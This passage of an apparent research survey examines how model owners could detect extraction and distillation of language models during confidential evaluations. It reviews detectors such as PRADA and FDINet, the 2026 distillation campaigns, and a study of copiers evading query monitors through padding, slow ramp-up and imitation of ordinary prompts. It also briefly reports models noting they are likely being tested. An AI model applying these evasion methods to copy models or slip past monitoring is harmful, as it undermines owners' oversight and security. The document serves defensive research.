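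A false positive rate of 44% is too high to judge single queries reliably, but it may be low enough to judge a whole session. If those rates held for 1,000 questions, an honest session would produce about 440 flags and an extraction session about 950, and chance would almost never close that gap. The enclave would only need to keep a running count. However, this calculation assumes that the evaluator's questions resemble the honest sample, and a narrow test set could draw many flags throughout.

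A detector can also retain much more information about a client's queries than PRADA does. Extraction Monitor, a 2018 design that Yao and colleagues re-tested, trains its own copy of the model on each client's queries and flags the client when that copy becomes good. The copy's quality roughly measures how much of the model the client could have stolen. But honest clients also scored high in Yao and colleagues' tests, because a copy can learn a great deal from honest queries too.

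### Transformed queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) addresses a related problem, detecting attempts to find adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a model mislabels them. Finding one can take many queries that differ only a little, so the detector keeps each user's recent queries and raises an alarm when a new one is too close to its nearest neighbours among them.

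Chen and colleagues found that a detector that measures pixel distance is easy to evade, because a small rotation changes almost every pixel while leaving the content the same. Their detector instead passes each picture through a network they trained to give similar pictures similar codes, and measures the distance between the codes. The codes also take less space than the pictures. They also note that keeping users' queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk.

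They then devised a general attack on detectors with memory, which they call query blinding. The attacker transforms each query so that it looks like honest traffic, but can still work out from the reply how the model would have answered the original. Chen and colleagues report that their detector withstood the attack. Their result concerns adversarial examples, so it doesn't settle how well transformed queries would hide extraction. For text, the simplest analogues are rewording and translation, and a detector would need a similar learned measure of meaning to recognize them. Cryptographers have also proved that some kinds of extraction cannot be distinguished from honest use.

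### Charging for queries instead of raising an alarm

Dziedzic and colleagues make suspicious queries take more computation instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Before a user receives an answer, their computer must solve a puzzle that gets harder as their queries reveal more about the model. The computer must find text that, when added to a string from the server, gives a hash beginning with a certain number of zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, but the server can check a solution with a single hash.

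To estimate how much a query reveals, the owner splits its training data into parts and trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each part. Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 teachers for digits and 50 for CIFAR-10. The teachers vote on the answer, and the system adds random noise to the vote counts. This technique comes from differential privacy, the mathematics of limiting how much an answer reveals about individual training examples. The privacy loss is low when the teachers agree, because no single part of the data affects the answer much, and high when they are split.

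For digits, the noise added to each vote count has a standard deviation of 10. If 240 teachers vote for 7 and 10 vote for 1, the noise will almost never change the winner. If 130 vote for 7 and 120 for 1, the noise will change the winner with probability ½ · erfc(10/20), or about 24%, where erfc gives the area in the tails of a bell curve. The second query uses far more of the privacy budget.

The system adds up each user's privacy cost and compares it with the total expected from an honest user after the same number of queries. The work it requires of the user grows exponentially with the difference. Attackers' privacy costs rose up to 7 times faster than those of honest users. For 10,000 queries to the digit model, the system increased the time needed from 74 to 84 seconds for an honest user, and from 74 seconds to almost six hours for a Knockoff attacker who sent unrelated photographs.

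Attackers who sent realistic pictures needed little extra time. The MixMatch attack sent 8,000 digits from the same source as the honest users' queries, and its time rose from 59 to 67 seconds, the same 14% increase that honest users experienced. The resulting copy was 99.5% accurate, slightly better than the original's 99.4%. On CIFAR-10, the attack took 163 seconds instead of 132 and produced a copy with 92% accuracy. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that such an attacker needs a supply of realistic pictures, which may be hard to collect. Realistic questions for a language model are much easier to collect.

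Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who picked queries with a low privacy cost. Those attackers had to do less computation, but in most cases their copies were worse. Against an attacker with many accounts, they suggest basing the required computation on each query alone instead of a running total, but they did not test this.

### What each detector would need inside an enclave

Storing past queries is less of a problem when the detector runs in an enclave, because the queries stay inside it and are deleted when the session ends. Anything the owner must supply becomes a bigger concern, since it is another secret to load and another item for the evaluator to inspect.

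| Detector | What it remembers | What the owner supplies | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Selected past queries, 1 to 30 megabytes per client | Only the model's answers | Distance to every stored query with the same label |
| Chen and colleagues' detector | Codes of recent queries | A similarity network trained on its data | One pass through that network and a search for neighbours |
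| FDINet | Feature distances, if it links clients | Training examples and access to the model's layers | Distances to the anchors at five layers |
| SAME | Nothing | An autoencoder and an auxiliary model trained on its data | A run of both models |
| Proof of work | One number per user | 50 to 250 teachers trained on its data | An answer from every teacher |

PRADA is the easiest to put in an enclave. Its storage would be modest for text too, since 10,000 questions of 300 words each come to about 20 megabytes. FDINet has to read the model's layers during the run, which means copying out a large model's activations, and similar work slowed Pour Demain's tests by a third or more. SAME's auxiliary model has the same architecture as the original, so a language model that fills one graphics processor would need a second for its detector. Training 50 teachers, each on a fiftieth of the data, seems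 impractical for a frontier language model.

Proof of work also has a problem specific to enclaves, because the delay can leak information about the questions. The enclave could drop the puzzle and hold back each answer for the required time instead. But the company hosting the machine can see how long a session runs, and could infer from a long delay that the teachers had disagreed on the evaluator's questions.

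Detectors that learn their rules are also harder to inspect. PRADA takes fewer than 30 lines of pseudocode, and an evaluator who reads them can see that the alarm depends only on distances. FDINet's decision depends on the weights of a trained classifier, which nobody can check by reading. An owner could train the classifier to react to one particular question, so that the alarm would reveal whether that question was in the test. Keeping the weights secret would stop an evaluator from practicing against the detector, but the evaluator would then have to trust a program it cannot examine.

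### What changed for language models

Juuti and colleagues argued that PRADA would work on any data for which one can define a distance. That claim is harder to support for language models, because they have no fixed list of labels for sorting past queries and the distances between honest questions may not form a bell curve. Yao and colleagues expected FDINet to transfer to language models but tested it only on images, and Xie and colleagues likewise left other kinds of model to future work.

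Like PRADA, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) judges many queries together, but it does not use a bell curve. It tests whether the queries in a window of traffic, as a group, could have come from the same distribution as a reference set of honest queries. The window can hold one account's traffic or a mixture from many users, so the owner can look for extraction that an attacker has spread over accounts.

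Mixing attack queries with other queries weakens the signal. If 300 of the 10,000 queries in a window come from an attacker, only 3% of the window is unusual. In an evaluation, the window could be the session itself, where only the evaluator's own dummy queries can dilute the others. The verdict then depends on having a reference set of honest evaluations. Khilar, whose monitor also used only queries, concluded that it detected coordinated changes of topic rather than extraction itself.

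Other recent work on language models does not attempt detection. *DistillGuard* (2026) tests defences that alter or shorten the model's answers and leaves query detection to future work. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the answers that suspected copiers receive, so that a student model learns less from them. It assumes that a separate black-box detector has already flagged these users. It cites PRADA for the idea that the distribution of queries can reveal extraction.

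Altering the model's answers after an alarm would be a poor response in an evaluation. If the alarm were false, an honest evaluator would unknowingly grade altered answers and publish results that don't describe the model other people use. The two sides would do better to agree beforehand that an alarm stops the session or holds back the transcript, so that the evaluator at least knows something has happened.

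## The 2026 distillation campaigns and the signals that exposed them

PRADA and its successors assess a client using only its queries. The companies that reported large-scale copying of their language models in 2026 also had payment records, network addresses and request logs, which seem to have been more informative than the queries. Much of the evidence that exposed the copiers would be missing or useless in a confidential evaluation.

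### What Anthropic reported

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access through large networks of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation prompts with requests from unrelated customers.

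Other developers made similar complaints that month. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

Anthropic's second account, published in September in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven Chinese companies and much larger volumes than the first. The figures below are Anthropic's and are all minimums.

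| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million over 14 days in July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million over 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 over 20 days in March and April |
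| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers in between, so better detection may explain part of the increase.

Anthropic says the companies also found new sources of data. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Alibaba's operators made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to every request.

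### The October claim

On 12 October Anthropic announced that its defences were working. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives this reduction in reasoning tokens, of which distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer. Reasoning tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the working Claude writes before it answers.

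Anthropic regards this reasoning as the most valuable training data a copier can get, but the figure doesn't show that copiers collect fewer ordinary answers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so its total would fall if some copiers learned to avoid detection, even if they were extracting as much as before.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts and runs a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it. Persistent offenders face bans, usage caps and bills for blocked queries. Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%, which is plausible because few honest customers try to obtain hidden reasoning. The rate is weak evidence of how well a classifier could detect someone who copies the model by asking ordinary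 questions and keeping the answers.

Some of Anthropic's defences would work even if nobody could read the questions. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, which makes a transcript less useful for training. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts cannot change the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. Copiers had used such changes to make Claude reveal that reasoning. A model server inside an enclave could apply both defences automatically.

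The second rule can inconvenience honest evaluators. Anthropic warns that software may need adjusting if it shortens long conversations or changes tools midway, and evaluators who test models on long tasks may well use such software. Billing for blocked queries would not suit an enclave, because the owner would learn from the bill how many of the evaluator's questions the classifier had blocked.

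### The joint advisory and the replies

Three US agencies, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, made their own accusations on 8 September. In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and a sixth company, StepFun. They say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They recommend that US developers do three things:

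1. Detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Warning signs include usage out of proportion to the price of a subscription, new accounts that immediately use the maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business.
2. Subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the copies gain less from them.
3. Share information with other developers, cloud companies and resellers, to expose campaigns that are spread across several of them.

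Altered answers spoil an honest evaluator's results and might not fool a dishonest one, since the agencies say the accused companies already run quality checks to spot such countermeasures.

The advisory is weaker confirmation of Anthropic's account than it looks, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may be relying partly on the same evidence. Some of the details are also doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. They also say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic describes the campaigns it traced as aimed at its Opus models.

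China denies the accusations. The Chinese embassy called a similar charge in an April White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September, Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that China had also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to contain Chinese AI. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October claims.

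Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues in the February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. Outsiders can't easily check its attributions, because the metadata behind them is in its own logs. Even if Anthropic has some of the culprits or volumes wrong, its descriptions of how it caught the copiers are still useful to a detector's designer, who needs to know which kinds of evidence exist.

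### Which signals survive in a confidential evaluation

The signals that Anthropic and the agencies describe fall into five kinds.

| Kind of signal | Examples from the 2026 campaigns |
|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Throwaway email addresses, stolen or virtual payment cards, one payment method behind many accounts |
| Network and request metadata | Related IP addresses, known proxy services, request details that matched named employees |
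| Coordination between accounts | Identical traffic at the same moments, a second pool of accounts that took over after Anthropic banned the first |
| Volume and timing | New accounts at maximum usage, a rapid switch to a newly released model |
| Content of the prompts | One template in thousands of variations, attempts to obtain hidden reasoning, requests to grade other models' answers |

Checks on identity and payment mostly look for people who hide who they are, whereas an evaluator signs a contract under its own name. But that name can hide who controls the company. Anthropic says MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it, and a copier could set up an evaluation company in the same way. Anthropic also found that copiers often got fraudulent accounts through education, security research and startup programmes, which give applicants easier access because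 of their apparent purpose. An application to evaluate a model has the same advantage.

Even an honest evaluator's transcripts can become training data if somebody steals or buys them, as SenseTime allegedly bought ordinary users' transcripts. A detector cannot prevent this, because it happens after the session. The owner can ask who funds the evaluator and use the contract to limit who may hold the transcripts and how they may use them. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that policy on distillation should focus on illegitimate access to models. But a dishonest evaluator has legitimate access, so the contract has to cover what happens to the answers.

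Anthropic's attributions relied mostly on network and request metadata. For the February campaigns, it cites IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Moonshot's request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and Anthropic traced DeepSeek's to specific researchers. This evidence helps identify who is sending the queries, but the owner of a model under evaluation already knows that. The evaluator sends everything over one encrypted connection, so the owner sees an address it expected and none of the details inside the requests.

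The address also cannot show whether the questions are the evaluator's own. According to Anthropic, some of Alibaba's accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too. An evaluator could likewise send another company's questions into the enclave from its own address.

Coordination between accounts is not available as a signal when there is only one account. The closest equivalent is an extraction split across several sessions, so that no detector processes all the queries. If a single evaluator runs every session, the owner can at least limit how many it grants, but evaluators working together could get around that limit.

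The agencies' advice to share information between companies faces the same difficulty. Anthropic describes a campaign in which Zhipu had another US developer's model solve hacking challenges and had Claude grade the answers, so each developer could see only its own part. An honest evaluator might well test one company's model and use another's as an automatic grader, which would divide the evidence in the same way.

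Hiding the queries affects volume and timing signals least, because the enclave's host can still measure them from outside. But the patterns that make an ordinary subscriber suspicious are normal for an evaluator, who sends queries at full speed from the start and wants to test the newest model immediately. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, and an evaluator with a public leaderboard would have good reason to do the same.

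A limit on the number of queries is more useful than a search for suspicious patterns. At 10,000 queries a session, MiniMax would have needed 1,300 sessions to collect its 13 million exchanges, more than any owner would grant. Smaller campaigns are harder to rule out. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would fit into 15 sessions, and the 100,000 queries that Google reported would fit into 10. The February campaigns also averaged about 670 exchanges per account, well under any limit that would allow a benchmark to run.

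Only a detector inside the enclave could use the content of the prompts. Anthropic describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its conclusions with complete reasoning. The prompt looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. Honest evaluators also ask repetitive, narrow questions, so a detector that looked for what Anthropic calls the hallmarks of distillation would flag many of them.

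Attempts to obtain hidden reasoning are a better signal. The two sides can agree before the session whether the evaluator may see the model's reasoning. If they agree that it may not, any attempt to extract the reasoning breaks the agreement, and the detector can recognise the breach without a baseline of benign use. An evaluator who wants to test whether the model can be tricked into revealing secrets would have to declare that beforehand.

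Requests to grade other models' answers also stand out. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi all used Claude as a judge, and a test of a model's own abilities has little need for such requests. Replayed conversations may be recognisable too. The ones Xiaomi sent to Claude contained names and contact details from hundreds of its users, which a prepared test set should not contain. A program could check for all three signals by reading one query at a time, with no record of earlier sessions. These checks would not catch a copier who sends only ordinary questions.

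Copiers also test what a defence will miss. Anthropic describes one company that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company then built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked. Anthropic could see these requests in its logs, but a model's owner would see nothing if an evaluator practised on its own copy of a detector.

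### How much copying is worth

Whether an owner needs a strong detector, or any detector at all, depends on how much a copier gains from distillation. The accusers think it gains a great deal. The agencies call distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy. They consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data taken from other models. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It says the research also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The September report gives no figures for this research.

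Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Olmo 3, is more sceptical. He responded to the February disclosure in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, where he argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough to matter. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates their total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens of example answers in the comparable stage of training, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable.

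He doubts that volume is a good measure, though. Researchers have often seen a strong teacher's answers make a student worse, and finding out which answers help is a research problem. He also points out that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. The student has to produce those attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power, and a teacher's answers can't replace them.

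But a teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by writing the tasks or scoring the student's attempts. LawAI counts scoring as distillation in the current sense of the word. If Anthropic is right that Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, score training data and judge its models' outputs, Lambert's objection is somewhat weaker. He had considered grading in DeepSeek's case and thought it extremely unlikely that the requests fed a live training run, because the access was so scattered.

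In the September figures, Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. At Lambert's rates, these would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times the Olmo 3 data. That is probably too high, since many of the exchanges may have been shorter than he assumed, but the amount is still hard to dismiss as an experiment. The volume doesn't show how much the harvested data improved Alibaba's models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the data.

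In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

An evaluation session is small by any of these standards. At Lambert's rates, 10,000 exchanges yield 100 to 250 million tokens, or roughly 1% of the Olmo 3 data. That would do little to improve a large model's general ability, although Khilar's experiment suggests that even fewer exchanges can teach a small model a narrow skill. The owner's loss also depends on what other available models can do. Lambert thinks Claude's skill at long tasks with software tools was especially worth copying in February because no other model quite matched it, and he expected that advantage to shrink within months. By the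 same reasoning, an owner has most to lose when the model under test is unreleased.

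## The October 2026 study of extraction under query monitoring

A detector inside an enclave has to rely mainly on the content of the queries. In a preprint submitted on 9 October 2026, Khilar measured how much that content reveals on an ordinary chat service, where a copier can spread its queries over many accounts with no other link between them. Khilar also trained a student model on the queries and answers from each simulated campaign, which shows how much a copier loses by staying hidden.

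### The copier and the ordinary users

The study simulates a copier trying to train a student model that is good at mathematics. The copier controls 50 accounts that together send about 1,640 prompts a week, and each sends about as many as an ordinary account. In the main campaign, the prompts come from MetaMathQA, a public dataset of computer-generated maths problems. Other campaigns mix in ordinary prompts or use only prompts that people wrote.

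The background traffic comes from WildChat, a public log of real ChatGPT conversations, with scrambled IP addresses standing in for accounts. Khilar developed the detectors on one million turns of this log, then froze every setting and ran them once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. A detection counts only if the alarm goes off with the campaign in the traffic and stays silent without it. Of the 184 predictions Khilar wrote down before the experiments, 74 failed outright.

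### How the monitor works

Each week the monitor looks for a group of accounts whose prompts are unusual when taken together:

1. A small language model turns each prompt x into a list of numbers φ(x), so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. For several hundred random vectors ω, the monitor adds up e^(−iω·φ(x)) over all of an account's prompts. Each term is an arrow of length 1 whose direction depends on the prompt's meaning. Arrows from prompts on one subject point roughly the same way and add up, while arrows from scattered prompts mostly cancel.
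3. The monitor subtracts what the previous four weeks of ordinary traffic would have produced and rescales the rest. A subject that is popular with everyone therefore doesn't count as unusual.
4. It compares every pair of accounts to see whether they depart from normal in the same direction, and picks out the group that does so most strongly.
5. It gives the group a score, T = log S₄ − log S₀.₅. S₄ measures how tightly the group's prompts cluster around a broad subject, and S₀.₅ measures how many are near-duplicates.
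6. It raises the alarm if T is higher than about 99% of the scores from past weeks.

Khilar calls this the two-scale detector and also tested two variants. Mixing ordinary prompts into an account's queries makes the account's departure from normal smaller but hardly changes its direction. The "hollowed" detector therefore ignores the size of the departure and compares only directions. The "multi-outlier" detector scores up to 20 candidate groups instead of one and keeps the highest score.

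The comparison also included the window test from *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. Its statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity among the queries in the window, plus the average similarity among the honest reference queries, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. It is near zero when the sets match. In the paper's own tests, it caught every window of 1,500 queries that came entirely from an attacker and falsely flagged 0.3% of honest windows. In the same tests, PRADA, applied to text, flagged 52% of honest users and 49% of attackers.

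On WildChat, the discrepancy test gave false alarms in 11.6% of cases, although Khilar had set it to give 1%. Its developers had drawn their honest reference queries and honest test queries from the same pool, whereas the subjects real users ask about change from week to week, which probably explains much of the difference. The two-scale detector gave 0.7% false alarms in the same comparison.

### Four propositions about what a monitor can see

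Khilar organises the experiments around four propositions, which apply standard arguments to this problem.

The first concerns ordinary users who behave like the copier. Suppose a group of such users is present in any given week with probability π. Then a detector with a false alarm rate of at most α catches the copier with probability at most α/π, because a week with the copier's campaign looks exactly like an ordinary week with the group. Weeks with the group make up a share π of all ordinary weeks, so even if every false alarm fell on them, the alarm rate there would be at most α/π. If α is 1% and the group appears in half of all weeks, the detector catches the copier at most 2% of the time.

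The second describes how the threshold depends on the number of groups in ordinary traffic. If that traffic contains ν groups on average, the owner must set the threshold so that only a share −ln(1 − α)/ν of groups would pass it. With 100 groups and α = 1%, that share is about one in 10,000, so a campaign has to be more unusual than all the other groups to set off the alarm. The data fitted this only loosely, because the two-scale detector's threshold did not rise as the population grew.

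The third result gives the time to detection. The average number of weeks needed is roughly a constant divided by D(P₁‖P₀), the average evidence that a week of the campaign gives against the traffic being ordinary. The constant is about 3.8 if the detector may give a false alarm 1% of the time and miss 10% of campaigns. A campaign that produces 0.5 units of evidence a week is therefore detected after about eight weeks on average. Halving that evidence by imitating users delays detection to about 15 weeks, and only perfect imitation prevents it.

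The fourth identifies the campaign that is hardest to detect. Let p be the share of ordinary prompts that would be useful to the copier, and c the share of useful prompts the copier wants among its own. The copier does best to use only prompts that real users send and change only the proportion of useful ones. Each query then provides an average of d(c‖p) = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)) units of evidence.

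In WildChat, p is 1.48% for mathematics. If half of the copier's prompts are mathematics, d is 1.42, and an ideal monitor that already knew which accounts to watch would need only about three queries to catch it. To stay hidden from such a monitor, the copier can send only about √(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α)) more useful prompts than ordinary users would. Over 12 weeks, with n = 19,680 queries and α = 1%, this allows 51 extra maths prompts on top of the 291 that ordinary users would have sent. The limit grows with the square root of n, so four times as many queries hide only twice as many extra prompts. Real monitors do not know which accounts to watch, so the copier can hide many more.

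### What the detectors caught

The table gives the results for the 17 later weeks, in populations of 64 to 252 accounts. The last two rows show honest users running GSM8K, a public benchmark of school maths problems.

| Traffic | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users only (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Copier sending dataset problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
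| Copier mixing in half ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Least detectable campaign | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Honest benchmark run from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Honest benchmark run from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

Broad honest tests rarely set off the alarm. In the development weeks, MMLU, a benchmark that covers many subjects, set off the two-scale detector 2% to 7% of the time. A narrow honest test therefore looks more like extraction than a broad one.

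The detection rates also depend on the copier being a large part of the traffic. Its accounts made up 14% to 50% of each test population, and Khilar found no usable detector when the share was 2.5% or less. A campaign that grew slowly was much harder to detect than one that started at full volume, because its queries entered the past weeks of traffic that the monitor uses as its baseline. Slow growth cut the hollowed detector's success from 98% to 32% and the multi-outlier detector's from 89% to zero.

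### What the copier learned

For each campaign, Khilar fine-tuned a small student model on the prompt-answer pairs that the campaign would have collected. The main student was SmolLM2-360M, an open model with 360 million parameters. Before fine-tuning, it solved 14 of 400 GSM8K problems, or 3.5%. The table shows how many percentage points it gained.

| Campaign | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
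|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset problems only | 7.5 | 10.4 | 15.9 |
| Half dataset problems, half ordinary prompts | 3.9 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| Least detectable campaign | Not tested | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Padding, which means filling half the campaign with dummy queries, reduced the gain by 48% at 1,000 queries, 27% at 3,000 and 24% at 10,000. The dummy queries were ordinary prompts that did not help the student on the benchmark, so the student learned about as much from a padded campaign as from an unpadded one half its size. Padding let the copier evade the two-scale and multi-outlier detectors every time, and the hollowed detector about four times in ten.

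The least detectable campaign consisted of real WildChat prompts, half of them mathematics. The copier gave up 79% of the gain at 3,000 queries to evade all three detectors. The lower figure at 10,000 is unreliable because the copier had run out of maths prompts and was reusing them. The campaign was less well hidden than the detection rates suggest. A week with the campaign got a higher hollowed score than an ordinary week about 97% of the time, though rarely high enough to set off the alarm. A detector that added up the scores over several weeks might catch it, but Khilar did not test one. Part of the difference may come from how Khilar built the copier's accounts, since even accounts filled with random real prompts tended to score higher than ordinary ones.

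In this setting, no campaign that evaded every detector gained more than 42% as much as an easily detected campaign of the same size. But this limit applies only to a student model that lacks the skill. Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model that already solved about a third of the problems, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths prompts and no more from 900. It seems to have learned how to format its answers, and padding did not measurably reduce its gain. In another run, the same model gained 6.0 points from 7,550 prompts taken from one group of similar WildChat conversations, 48% of the 12.6 points it gained from dataset problems. The detectors caught a smaller campaign of that kind at most 7% of the time.

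### How far to trust the gains

The evidence for the trade-off comes from one small student model, one benchmark and two training runs per campaign. The least detectable campaign's 2.2-point gain amounts to about nine more problems solved out of 400, so exactly how much avoiding detection reduces the student's gain is uncertain.

The students learned from existing answers, not from a live teacher. The answers to the dataset problems came from the dataset, and the answers to the WildChat prompts were ChatGPT's original replies. The campaigns therefore differ in their answers as well as their questions. The gap between the campaigns might have been smaller if the same teacher had answered both sets of questions.

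A live teacher could also give the copier more to learn from. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained students on the reasoning summaries that commercial frontier models show their users, and these students gained some real ability. The researchers also tested a copier that gives more weight to the answers that help its student most. Against the best published defences, which alter the teacher's answers, this weighting raised the student's accuracy by roughly 50% compared with training on all the answers equally. The copier sent no extra queries, so a limit on queries would not have affected this improvement.

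### Why useful and ordinary prompts are scarce

Few people ask a chatbot the questions a copier needs to train a good student model. The copier's pool of WildChat conversations held only 2,933 maths prompts. Khilar narrowed these to the 972 most like the benchmark, and a campaign built from them gained only 1.1 points at 3,000 queries.

The copier could instead write useful questions in the style of ordinary users. Khilar had a language model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrite 5,000 maths problems as chat messages, but a simple classifier recognised most of them, and only 395 (7.9%) passed as real. The best campaign built from these rewrites evaded every detector and gained 4.4 points, which is where the 42% limit comes from. It contained the equivalent of only 151 different prompts. A frontier model would probably write more convincing messages, so this obstacle may shrink as models improve.

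Companies that forward their own customers' requests, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude, already have plenty of such prompts. If the forwarded traffic has the same patterns as the users it comes from, the first proposition implies that no monitor can detect it from the queries alone. Khilar did not simulate this and calls it the most important experiment still to do.

### From campaigns to evaluations

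The table compares the number of queries in an evaluation with the numbers in the 2026 campaigns and in Khilar's experiments.

| Source of the queries | Queries | Accounts | Rate per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's campaign, May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | Several hundred a day |
| A company forwarding its customers' requests, 2026 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About six a day |
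| DeepSeek, as Anthropic reported in February | Over 150,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Khilar's simulated copier | 1,640 a week | 50 | About five a day |
| One benchmark in an enclave | Roughly 2,000 to 10,000 | 1 | All in one session |

Khilar's main student gained 15.9 points from 10,000 queries, including 7.5 from the first 1,000. An owner who cut the query limit from 10,000 to 1,000 would therefore remove only about half of the copier's gain.

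The gain would not be worth using up an evaluation session. After 10,000 queries the student solved about 19% of the problems, while Qwen2.5-0.5B, which anyone can download, solved 34% without any help. Skills that no open model has would be worth more to a copier, but the study did not measure how quickly a student picks them up.

All the queries in a session come from one known evaluator, so the detector does not have to find the suspicious group, the step that failed in Khilar's larger populations. This puts it in the same position as the ideal monitor, which needs about three queries to detect a campaign that is half mathematics. But if the detector compares queries with ordinary chat, an honest maths benchmark would trigger it even sooner.

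Other legitimate tests look different from ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a detector that classified whole exchanges as real use or tests. It identified conventional tests much more easily than real traffic. The models also wrote that they were probably in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from such tests, compared with 0.018% of samples from real use.

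The first proposition becomes the main obstacle if the baseline is honest evaluations instead of ordinary chat. Suppose one honest session in five is a maths benchmark, and a copier sends the same kind of questions in the same way. A detector that gives false alarms in 1% of honest sessions can then catch the copier at most 1%/0.2 = 5% of the time. Accepting false alarms in 10% of honest sessions would raise the ceiling to 50%, but the detector would reach it only if every false alarm fell on an honest maths evaluator.

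A copier who poses as an evaluator of the skill it wants to copy also avoids the shortage of prompts that limited Khilar's copier. Good maths questions are rare in chat, but a maths evaluator would be expected to send them, and public datasets contain many thousands. Such a copier therefore does not face the trade-off between learning and visibility, and it does not need padding either.

The trade-off returns if the evaluator has to say beforehand what it will test. Hardly any honest sessions declared as tests of harmful content, for example, would consist of maths problems, so π is close to zero and the ceiling disappears. A copier would have to disguise its maths questions as questions about harm or hide them among real ones, and every dummy query would use up part of the session's limit. Session length matters here. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, when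 5% of the queries came from the attacker, the test caught 74% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 1% of windows of 100.

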